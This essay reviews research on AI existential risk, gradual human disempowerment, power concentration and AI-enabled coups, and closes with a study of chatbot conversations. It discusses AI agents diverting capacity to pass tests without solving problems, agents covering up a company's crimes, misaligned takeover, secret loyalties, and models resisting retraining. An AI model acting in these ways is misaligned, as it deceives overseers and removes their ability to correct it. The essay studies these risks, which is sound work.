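Kulveit and colleagues imagine a society that may run smoothly while people lose their say in it, whereas Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, imagines one that breaks down. In the usual story, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that each weaken society a little, until an event it could once have survived sets off a collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much but the total does.

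Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fakes are so common that reasonable public debate has become almost impossible. Criminals use hijacked smart fridges and other household devices to attack power grids, while governments watch nearly everyone. These problems make one another worse. For example, people who trust neither the news nor the government may ignore good advice during a blackout.

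The account gives people who work on present harms and people who worry about extinction a reason to cooperate, since today's harms could be early steps towards a catastrophe. But a society can collapse while every AI system in it still obeys someone, so the process the account describes is often a route to disaster without loss of control. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how to find the critical threshold. Without a way to find it, it is hard to tell whether a bad year of scams and layoffs has brought collapse closer or been absorbed by society.

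### People who fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that both of these gradual accounts describe people as onlookers. Jedlička says that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the risk worse, and leave out feedback that could dampen it, such as conflict and organised resistance.

People have often resisted automation. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison AI training data. Jedlička thinks resistance could grow, because AI threatens highly skilled workers who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Expectations alone can also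 change events, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail.

He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States leaves much more to companies. AI is therefore likely to spread at different speeds and with different results. In the Chinese case, Jedlička treats concentrated state power as something that could slow or soften the arrival of AI.

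The charge is a little unfair, because both accounts include resistance. In Kasirzadeh's diagram, the line of rising risk zigzags to allow for temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens who resist surveillance, although governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but expect states with advanced AI to predict unrest and stop it. Resistance never wins in either account, and Jedlička is right that neither does much to show why it would always lose.

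Kulveit and colleagues have a good answer, at least for the later stages of disempowerment. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Hollywood studios needed writers in 2023, but a studio whose AI could write equally good scripts would lose little if its writers walked out. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Past resistance is therefore a good reason to expect people to fight while they are still hard to replace, but a weaker reason to expect them to win after that. Differences between countries may not last either, if those that hold back on AI fall behind in wealth and military strength. Even so, if countries start from different positions and their citizens can still resist, gradual disempowerment is not the default outcome that simply extending present trends would suggest.

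### The loss that nobody counts

Economists also use externalities to explain why sensible people might create a danger they would all prefer to avoid. An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, such as smoke from a factory. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, builds a mathematical model in which delegating work to AI causes such a harm. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views in the paper are his own.

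In the model, each firm installs AI capacity and hands it over to an AI agent. The agent uses some of the capacity for useful work and diverts the rest to something its owner doesn't want, such as passing a performance test without solving the real problem. If X is the total amount of capacity that all the agents divert, the probability of a common loss, which destroys part of the economy's output, is

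q(X) = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ sets how dangerous diversion is. Investors know about this danger and take it into account when they decide what a firm is worth. But each firm is tiny, so its owner treats q as fixed, much as a driver treats the day's traffic as fixed when deciding whether to take the car.

In one of Pinter's examples, the agents divert 11.37% of capacity, and the probability of a common loss is 5.53%. If there were a thousand equal firms and one of them stopped all diversion, the probability would fall only to 5.52%. No owner has much reason to pay for such a small improvement, although every owner would gain if they all paid.

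Market forces draw some AI agents back to useful work. When agents do less of it, firms need fewer employees, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and the agents are rewarded partly for profit. A higher chance of a common loss weakens this effect because it lowers the expected profit from useful work but not the reward for passing a test.

Pinter proves that a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off if some diversion is already occurring and extra diversion doesn't cause too much further diversion. In one example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, while the best amount for society is about 0.86. The result can reverse in an economy with two industries. If electronics makers install more AI, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw software agents back to useful work. A tax on AI capacity in the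 wrong industry could therefore do harm.

Nobody knows how large these effects are. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible numbers, and their twelve central estimates put the annual chance of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. These estimates come from language models and describe 10,000 imaginary software firms, so they only illustrate how Pinter's model works. It is better established that one firm's agents can harm another, and Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

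### One firm, three firms or ten

This economy of tiny firms is the opposite of a concentrated one. A toy case shows how the number of firms matters. Its numbers are invented and don't come from Pinter.

Suppose that n identical firms each choose x, the amount of work they delegate to AI. Each firm picks the x that maximises

10x − x²/2 − (6/n)x

The first term is what the firm earns by delegating. The second is a cost that grows as the firm hands over tasks less suited to AI. Every unit of delegation also causes an expected loss of 6, which the n firms share equally, so the firm that causes it bears only 6/n. The firm also bears a share of the losses from other firms' delegation, but it leaves them out of the calculation because its choice of x doesn't affect them.

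A firm stops delegating when one more unit would bring it no gain. This happens when 10 − x − 6/n = 0, or x = 10 − 6/n. The last column of the table includes each firm's share of the losses that all the firms cause.

| Number of firms | Amount each firm delegates | What each firm ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.4 | −6.6 |

Three firms each delegate twice as much as a single firm would, and gain nothing from it. Ten firms end up worse off than if none of them had used AI. If they could bind one another to delegate only 4, each would end up with 8, but each would then be tempted to delegate more. Concentration can therefore reduce this kind of risk, for the same reason that someone who owns a whole lake is less likely to overfish it than ten people who share it.

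The conclusion depends on who bears the loss. If there is only one firm but nine-tenths of the loss falls on people outside it, the last term shrinks from 6x to 0.6x, and the firm delegates 9.4, as much as each of the ten firms that shared the whole loss. A real company is closer to this case. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while an AI system that nobody could control might harm billions of people who own no shares in the company. The directors would also be victims of an AI takeover, so they have a personal reason to be careful, but only if they believe a takeover could happen.

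The toy case also leaves out any reward for finishing first, which would make competing firms even more reckless. But it leaves out the dangers of relying on one company, too. If that company makes a serious mistake, there is no rival using a safer design. Whoever controls the only advanced AI might also use it to seize power.

Pinter gets a similarly mixed result when he lets a single controller direct the AI agents of many firms, as a large AI provider might. Putting more firms under one controller can increase or reduce diversion. A large controller takes into account that diversion endangers all its clients, which encourages useful work. But it also takes into account that diversion reduces its clients' demand for labour and so lowers the wages they pay, which makes diversion less costly.

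### Which links hold now

Several links in these arguments rest on observed facts. Large companies have used their importance to bargain with governments, and states and companies are competing to build more capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation. Firms can also harm others when they use AI agents, although nobody has measured how often this happens or how much capacity the agents divert.

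The links that lead to loss of control are still conditional. Competition has to weaken safety work enough, and for long enough, that someone deploys a dangerous system. For gradual disempowerment, AI has to replace most people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and institutions then have to stop responding to them despite elections, habit and protest. Even that would not be enough to make disempowerment permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis published in October, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. A city's residents depend completely on its power grid, for example, but they are not disempowered as long as they can replace the people who run it.

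Concentration could either raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI, so simply reducing it is a poor remedy. Breaking up the largest AI company would weaken its influence over legislators, but it would also add another competitor to the AI race.

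## The view that rule by a few and loss of control are separate risks

A few powerful organisations could do permanent harm without anyone losing control of AI, because their systems might do exactly what the organisations wanted. On this view, a takeover by machines and permanent rule by a handful of people are two disasters with different causes. Preventing one could leave the other just as likely, or make it more likely.

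### Whose orders the AI follows

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes both risks as starting when humanity develops superhuman AI. In an AI takeover, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, whereas in an AI-enabled coup, a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them.

They consider coups about as important as AI takeover but much more neglected. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, likewise complains that "fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots" have overshadowed the political and economic risks. His main concern is also about the future, although his complaint resembles the distraction argument. He explores an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

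Davidson and colleagues argue in their full report that an AI workforce loyal to one leader would free him from relying on soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to fire on a crowd. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would also make rulers less dependent on people, but unlike a coup, it could happen without anyone planning it.

The word "alignment" causes confusion here because an AI that obeys a dictator's every order is aligned with the dictator while serving the public very badly. Writers who say that power concentration would remain a problem after someone solved alignment usually mean alignment with whoever operates the system. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* uses the word this way, and warns that obedient AI could produce states more stable and totalitarian than any before them.

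Some people would give up control on purpose. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a November dispute over whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, notes that Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports such a handover, but doubts him because of his writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements. A voluntary handover would involve neither a coup nor a rebellion, but it would still be a loss of control if nobody could reverse it.

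### Fewer than 25 people

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It appeared in November in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published the report on coups.

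The 23% figure assumes that superintelligence arrives and developers solve alignment, so it isn't the overall chance of rule by fewer than 25 people. If, for illustration, superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and developers then have a 50% chance of solving alignment, the chance of both is 40%. The chance of reaching rule by fewer than 25 people in this way is then 0.40 × 0.23, or about 9%. A complete estimate would also have to include seizures of power with weaker or less reliable AI.

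The event is also defined narrowly, excluding a junta of thirty or a dictator who rules one country forever while others stay free. Because "this century" leaves more than seventy years, the figure can't be compared directly with Christiano's estimate of about 50% over the next three years.

The 23% rests largely on personal judgement, as nonplus makes clear. The ranges around it are wide, and they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can expose inconsistencies in someone's guesses, but it can't add knowledge the person doesn't have. Multiplying the guesses also magnifies small changes in them. If a would-be ruler has to overcome three obstacles, the chance of overcoming all three is 12.5% with a 50% chance at each, and 21.6% with a 60% chance at each.

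The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, because readers can check the reasoning behind it. Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already controls the police and army, so he doesn't need a coup at home. In the other, a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company, combining the company's technology with the state's legal authority and armed force.

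Routes that involve only a company leader total about 8%. The main obstacle is the government of the company's home country, which would probably notice the threat and could stop it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, is less reassuring. The top AI companies have been within a few months of one another in progress, but the leader could gain unprecedented power in an intelligence explosion. The government's advantage therefore depends on how quickly it notices what is happening inside the company.

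Heads of government also have the most to gain from replacing their staff. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of American presidential power, and that AI eliminates those constraints. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains a related problem for autocrats. A talented general wins wars but is also well placed to start a coup, so dictators usually choose loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that rulers can use AI to escape this problem, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by doing without them.

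A ruler can't be sure that AI will work as a tool of control. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, and Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to manipulate whatever the AI reads. A ruler who replaces his generals with AI also still has to trust the AI. Gunitsky recalls a Stanisław Lem story in which a paranoid king kills his ministers and family, then has himself mechanically extended throughout his capital until nobody is left to betray him, but when he falls asleep, his dreams begin to conspire against him.

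### When good news is also bad news

Suppose researchers test a new model a million times, and it always does what its operator asks and always allows a shutdown. This should reassure people who worry about loss of control but make people who worry about a coup more anxious, because such a model would follow an order that many soldiers would refuse. Rivasseau's AI agents, which covered up crimes for a company, should worry the second group for the same reason.

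The table uses the 23% estimate to illustrate the trade-off. It keeps the invented 80% chance of superintelligence and varies the chance that developers solve alignment. For simplicity, it ignores cases where people seize power with unreliable AI.

| Chance of solving alignment | Rule by fewer than 25 people | Superintelligence arrives unaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.6% | 60% |
| 50% | 9.2% | 40% |
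| 90% | 16.6% | 8% |

Better alignment makes rule by a few more likely here, but that is a bad reason to leave AI unaligned. If the two disasters are equally bad, what matters is their combined probability, which solving alignment lowers as long as unaligned superintelligence leads to loss of control more than 23% of the time. The standard argument implies a much higher figure. Davidson has argued that a single person taking over the world might be worse than an AI doing so. If rule by a few were twice as bad, the figure would have to be above 46% for solving alignment to reduce the expected harm.

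A model that refuses harmful orders offers some protection against a coup. Whether it also threatens human control depends on what it does after refusing. If it declines a task but lets its developers retrain it, it is still under their control. But a coup leader who controls the training can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A model that resisted retraining would be harder to misuse, and also harder to correct if its own judgement were wrong. Developers can't solve this problem just by making the model more or less obedient, so they also need to limit what any one person can order or change.

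Some evidence, such as faster progress in military AI, should increase concern about both risks. Cotra expects armies to depend on AI for protection against other armies' AI. If the American and Chinese systems were both misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. If the systems were obedient, whoever controlled them could have enormous power.

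Some safety research also helps with both risks. Davidson and colleagues warn of secret loyalties, in which an AI seems to serve an institution but works for someone else. An auditor looking for hidden goals might find them whether training produced them by accident or an insider planted them.

### Who gets to say no

Many proposals for preventing loss of control would limit who may build advanced AI or give someone the authority to stop its developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications.

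Amodei asked for less in a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In passages quoted by Public TV, an Indian news outlet, he compared the most advanced models to aeroplanes and called for compulsory testing and for the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release. Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws because, Amodei explains, rules written too early could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most important risks.

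Either plan would give some official a great deal of power over AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that defences designed for superintelligence centralise power and make society less resilient. They returned to the subject in May 2026 in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted much of their account of AI's economic effects but thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" government action.

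Thompson hadn't defined "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan did in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Under their definition, an intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't occurred, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A president who used emergency powers to stop a company releasing a model, because criminals might one day misuse it, would be doing all three. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out such interventions, but they want a stronger justification for them.

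They doubt that restricting access to AI would work for long. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although those weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, its core techniques are well known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. Governments that kept trying would have to restrict more and more, first models that anyone can download and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. People would call for similar restrictions on the next powerful technology, so a response to one danger could become a permanent expansion of government power.

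Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as an example. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door into private communications, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action later removed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes finding flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biology materials that could help someone make a weapon. These defences don't all fail at once if a cheaper way to train models appears. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition won't be smooth, that restricting access may help in the short run, and that resilience requires competent government, which the United States often lacks.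 They also regard chip export controls as a modest measure, and voluntary testing before release as a relatively modest one.

Their essay is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone to prevent misuse. The argument is weaker when applied to loss of control, because in misuse the AI still does what some person wants. Better-protected hospital computers might keep out an escaped AI as well as a criminal, but they wouldn't help anyone regain control of the AI. A delay of a few months, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a small gain, could be valuable if developers used it to fix a system that might otherwise escape.

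Wide access also has dangers. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects that open-source models on ordinary computers will eventually pose the risks that frontier models pose today, unless somebody intervenes. He says this erodes "states' hard-earned monopoly on violence", though he recognises that many people find the likely interventions almost as appalling. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Advanced AI possible futures*, accepts that models anyone can download prevent power concentration, but says they require strong defences against misuse.

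Even that benefit may be limited, because a person with a laptop gets much less from a downloaded model than a company with a data centre does, and three companies control most of the world's AI computing capacity. Giving more people access also does not protect against a system that nobody can control, since each additional operator might let it escape.

A treaty that halted superintelligence would partly address both risks, because nobody would have a superintelligence to rule with. But somebody would have to inspect the world's large data centres and act against violators. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity to respond later. A head of government planning a coup could also use that capacity.

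The remedies for the two risks conflict less if limiting who can build AI does not also limit who can veto its use. Davidson and colleagues want rules for legitimate uses of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and several actors able to prevent a coup. A country could license only two companies to train the most powerful models and still require a court and a legislative committee to approve any military use. This would be slow, and rivals might not wait, but it would at least avoid giving one person the final say over every powerful system.

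### Could anyone keep the power?

People who warn about coups assume that somebody can control the AI that seizes power. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Control Inversion* that nobody could control a superintelligence for long. Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. He defines meaningful human control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

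He gives three reasons why people would lack these abilities. Control is a contest that people would lose to something faster and more strategic than they are. Even a perfectly aligned system would think so much faster and more deeply than its owners that their control would be impossible or meaningless. In practice, competition and the pressure to delegate weaken whatever controls developers try to build.

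Aguirre compares the owner of a superintelligence to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of his rapidly growing company. If he spends one working day on a decision, his staff work for ten weeks without him. Even loyal staff could be facing a different problem by the time he answers.

Aguirre concludes that superintelligence would absorb power from people instead of granting it, and that whoever built it first "would not control or possess it for long if at all". Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, takes Aguirre's paper to mean that even if superintelligence didn't kill us, we would have disempowered ourselves without intending to. If so, rule by a few could only be a stage on the way to loss of control, and the two risks would not be separate.

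People disagree about whether humans can keep a superintelligence working for them once they can no longer follow what it does. The estimate by nonplus assumes they can. Aguirre's first argument, about a contest, doesn't challenge the estimate, because a system that does what its controllers intend isn't their opponent. His argument about speed and depth does challenge it, because that argument applies even if alignment is perfect.

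Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* supports part of that argument. He sets aside whether a superintelligence would want to follow instructions and argues that it would be difficult to give it sensible ones. For example, a ruler might order it to keep him in power forever, without considering whether it may sedate him and lock him in a bunker.

However, a ruler may need much less than Aguirre's five abilities. Dictators can get what they want from their engineers and central bankers without understanding all of their work. If a superintelligence reliably cared about its owner's wishes, including the ones he forgot to mention, he could get his way without following its reasoning. Aguirre could answer that the owner would be trusting the system rather than controlling it, because he couldn't notice if its loyalty changed or correct it afterwards. That objection is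 serious for anyone planning to rule forever, but it doesn't show that the system's loyalty would change.

Aguirre also allows that developers might in theory keep control by using formally verified systems, which have mathematically proven properties, and by expanding the systems' abilities gradually. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. His paper therefore supports a prediction about the present course of development better than a claim that control is impossible.

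The argument also applies only to superintelligence. A weaker system might be enough to seize one country, and its owner could understand and correct it much more easily. Even a ruler who eventually lost control of a superintelligence might first have years to imprison opponents and abolish elections. The people living under him would suffer from the coup whether or not the AI later escaped.

*Control Inversion* recommends no policy, although Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, had already urged people to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. Its conclusion still matters for the race between governments. If Aguirre is right, the race is self-defeating because the winner can't control the superintelligence it builds. But if a government can keep a superintelligence obedient, winning could give it lasting power over everyone else, so its rivals have a strong reason to keep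 racing.

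## Has control already been lost? Definitions and measurements

Aguirre's warning is about superintelligence, which nobody has built. Other researchers argue that people are already losing control because of much weaker AI, and that they were losing it in other ways long before AI existed. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers who warn about loss of control seldom explain what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably.

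This definition concerns people's ability to get what they want, such as a steady supply of food, whether or not AI is involved. Most other definitions concern people's ability to constrain an AI system. Under this definition, the goals must take some effort to achieve. Wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as control, because it will rise anyway. A lottery winner isn't in control either, because nobody can win reliably without cheating.

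### Four conditions

Chin and colleagues think that a person, a company or a whole society needs four things to be in control.

1. It can set goals and change them. A traveller stuck in traffic can save a holiday by booking a later flight, while one who insists on the original flight may lose the whole trip.
2. It has a working control loop, which means that it senses what is happening, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again. A thermostat with a heater does this every few minutes.
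3. It has enough capacity to respond to whatever happens. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called this requisite variety. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard, and an office that can answer one complaint may fail if a thousand arrive at once.
4. Its parts pursue goals that fit its own. If a delivery company pays a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can scan the parcels and keep them.

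Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant, and at what level. When the *Titanic* sank, the captain lost the ship and his life, but some of the passengers still achieved their main goal of reaching America, though late and without their luggage. Chin and colleagues express this as a function f(g, s), which returns yes if system s can reliably achieve goal g, and no otherwise. Someone controls a goal if the function returns yes for at least one system available to them, so the same person can control one goal and not another.

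All four conditions can fail without any superintelligence. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch authorities used software to flag likely fraudsters among benefit claimants, and wrongly accused thousands of families. Chin and colleagues regard this as a failure of the fourth condition, because the software's apparent goal differed from its intended one. The third condition failed at the payments company Klarna. In 2024, Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and the company cut back on hiring. The assistant handled routine questions quickly, but service got worse in unusual cases, and Klarna had to start recruiting people again.

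People can lose control without an AI system gaining any. Evidence is easy to fake with AI and hard to check, so a court could receive more fakes than it has time to examine. The court would be less able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system would be deciding the cases.

Chin and colleagues conclude that loss-of-control scenarios have existed for a long time. This follows almost directly from their definition. When people miss trains, governments lose elections or societies suffer epidemics, somebody fails to achieve a goal that was within reach.

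### A town with one booking site

Suppose a seaside town gets nearly all its visitors through one website for holiday lets. Residents can't find anywhere to live, so the council decides to limit holiday lets to 500 homes.

The council meets the first condition because it has set a goal. It has more trouble with the second, because only the website has data on how many homes are on offer and how often people book them. The council relies on last year's tourism survey, so by the time it notices a rise, the summer is over. The third condition fails because the town employs two inspectors, and an owner who receives a fine can list the same flat again under another name. The fourth also fails, because the website earns a commission on every booking and the owners earn rent, so both have a reason to exceed the limit.

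The council has therefore lost control of its housing, though it still runs its schools and collects the rubbish. The website's managers have lost no control. The national government could probably restore the council's control by making the website share its data and remove unregistered flats, much as Britain's competition regulator got publishers better terms from Google.

Under the usual definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, none of this is a loss of control, even if an AI model ranks the flats, because the website's managers can change the model whenever they like. Under the definition of Chin and colleagues, the town's dependence is both a concentration of power in the website and a loss of control by the town. People who say corporations are the machine we should fear would then be right, but only because of how Chin and colleagues define "loss of control",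 and we could not infer from this what a future AI system might do.

The town example also shows a weakness in the definition. If the council gave up on the limit and set only goals that the website doesn't obstruct, it would soon achieve almost everything it set out to do, and on a simple reading it would be back in control. Chin and colleagues could answer that a council that can no longer set goals for housing fails the first condition in that area, and they do describe partial losses of this kind. This is a good answer, but it makes control hard to measure, because a researcher would have to count the goals that people have stopped setting, which are rarely recorded.

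### If every missed train counts

People who fear an AI takeover can object that this definition is too broad to single out what they fear, which is a one-time event that nobody can undo. If a missed train counts as a loss of control, the term covers everyday nuisances as well as the end of human influence over the future.

Switching between the wide and narrow meanings of "loss of control" partway through an argument can lead to two bad conclusions. The first is that an existential catastrophe has already begun, because humanity has lost control and losing control is such a catastrophe. The second is that losing control can't be very dangerous, because people have been losing it for centuries and are still here.

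Grading the losses solves part of the problem. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Stix and colleagues to describe any loss of control by its severity (how much harm it does) and its persistence (how long it lasts). A loss can be severe but brief. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that American share prices collapsed, but most recovered within the hour. The table applies the two scales to the cases so far.

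| Case | Who lost control | Severity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed train | One traveller | Slight | Until the next train |
| Flash Crash | Investors and exchanges | High | Less than an hour |
| Klarna's customer service | One company | Moderate | Until it recruited people again |
| Dutch benefits accusations | Thousands of families | High for each family | Years |
| Seaside town | Residents and the council | Moderate | Until a government steps in |
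| AI takeover | Humanity | Extreme | Possibly forever |

Chin and colleagues take a similar position. Since nobody can prevent every failure, they want people to build systems in which failures die down instead of spreading. For example, a lorry driver who skids on a wet road may slow down and deliver the goods on time, or may crash and die, depending on whether the driver can regain control after the same skid.

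A fair answer to the objection is that someone can use the wide definition and still single out the losses that are both extreme and permanent. But it usually takes longer to learn whether a loss is permanent than to see how severe it is. While the lorry is still skidding, calling the loss of control temporary or permanent is a prediction. The same is true of a society that relies more on AI every year, so saying that it has lost control for good requires evidence about whether it could get control back.

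### Did anyone have control to lose?

Another reply to the whole debate is that humans never had the control they supposedly risk losing. Chin and colleagues attribute this argument to Lee (2021). They also discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who compare political systems to turbulent ecologies and argue that outsiders can disturb such systems but never command them. Watson and Brezovec recommend "attunement", meaning studying how a system works and intervening in ways that suit it.

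Chin and colleagues think this is mostly a disagreement about words. They count someone as in control, however imperfectly, if that person observes a system, shapes its conditions and reliably gets the desired result. For example, a shepherd with a good dog can move a flock without commanding each sheep. Their best example for humanity as a whole is the ozone layer. Scientists noticed that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

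The argument about gradual disempowerment assumes only that people have partial control, and that losing it would leave them much worse off. The objection that nobody ever had control doesn't refute this argument, though it does work against the idea that humanity used to steer its own history. No parliament chose the industrial revolution, for example.

### Market shares

Researchers can measure some things that seem related to control, most easily market share. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supplied 88% of the language model services that businesses bought through APIs in late 2025. An API lets one company's software send requests to another company's model.

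Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. The sum for the three companies is at least about 2,580, which is the total if they split the 88% equally. American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when the sum is above 1,800.

The 88% figure covers what businesses buy in one market. It leaves out people who use chatbots directly and companies that download a model and run it on their own computers. It also doesn't measure how hard it would be for customers to leave a supplier. A business that dislikes one of the three suppliers can often send the same requests to another after fairly minor changes to its software.

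Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of computing capacity. That share is smaller than 88%, but the dependence may be more serious, because replacing a data centre takes years and a great deal of electricity. Judging a supplier's power requires knowing how long its customers would need to replace it and what they would do in the meantime.

Chin and colleagues use the 88% market share mainly to make a point about capacity. When thousands of officials and managers make decisions separately, their mistakes tend to differ, so some will get it right. If they all consult a few models with similar designs and overlapping training data, they may all make the same mistake at the same time. Switching suppliers doesn't help much if the next model has the same weakness. The market share is a reason to look for shared mistakes, but measuring them would require giving the models the same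 problems and comparing their errors.

### Wages and household spending

Kulveit and colleagues cite American figures for labour's share of GDP (60%) and consumer spending's share (70%). Both could serve as signs of people's economic influence, and a large fall in either would suggest that the economy had come to depend less on ordinary people.

Both figures measure money, which is only loosely connected to influence. In a hypothetical economy of 100 people with a total income of 100, 60 workers earn 1 each in the first year. Twenty years later, six engineers earn 10 each and nobody else has a job. Labour's share of income is 60% in both years, but 54 people have lost the ability to strike.

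Consumer spending could be even more misleading. If citizens came to live on government payments funded by taxes on AI companies, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, household spending might stay at 70% of GDP. The figure would measure how well people lived, but not whether they could do anything if the payments stopped.

The two figures are more useful together. If labour's share fell sharply while consumer spending held up, people would be living on something other than work, such as government payments or income from shares. Researchers could then identify the source, which matters because shareholders have a legal claim to their income, while people who receive government payments may depend on the next budget. Neither figure has yet shown a collapse in people's economic role, but both could stay steady for some time after a collapse had begun.

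### What people hand over to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, attempts to measure disempowerment directly. One of its researchers, Raymond Douglas, also worked on the gradual disempowerment argument. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

The team considered a person disempowered in a situation if they held false beliefs about it, made value judgements that weren't really their own, or acted against their values. Since the team could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, it mainly measured the potential for these things to happen. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each of the three kinds of harm in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case, the chatbot might confirm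 a user's account of a plot by the secret services.

Severe potential was rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

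The team also looked for signs of actual harm. It found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users, for instance, had ended relationships because of a conspiracy theory the chatbot had supported. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by the chatbot and regretted it at once. The team thinks the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

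A small percentage can still mean many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. But the 100 million is an assumption, and users of other chatbots may behave differently from Claude's.

The model's ratings also deserve some caution. The team found that over 95% of them were within one level of human ratings, but that is an easy test to pass on a four-level scale. A rater who marked every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the truth in all but the severe cases, which matter most.

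Two other findings are more relevant to regaining control. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. In the same feedback data, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the team couldn't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the kind of people leaving feedback had changed. People don't usually try to escape something they enjoy, and a company that trains its models on users' approval could make the problem worse.

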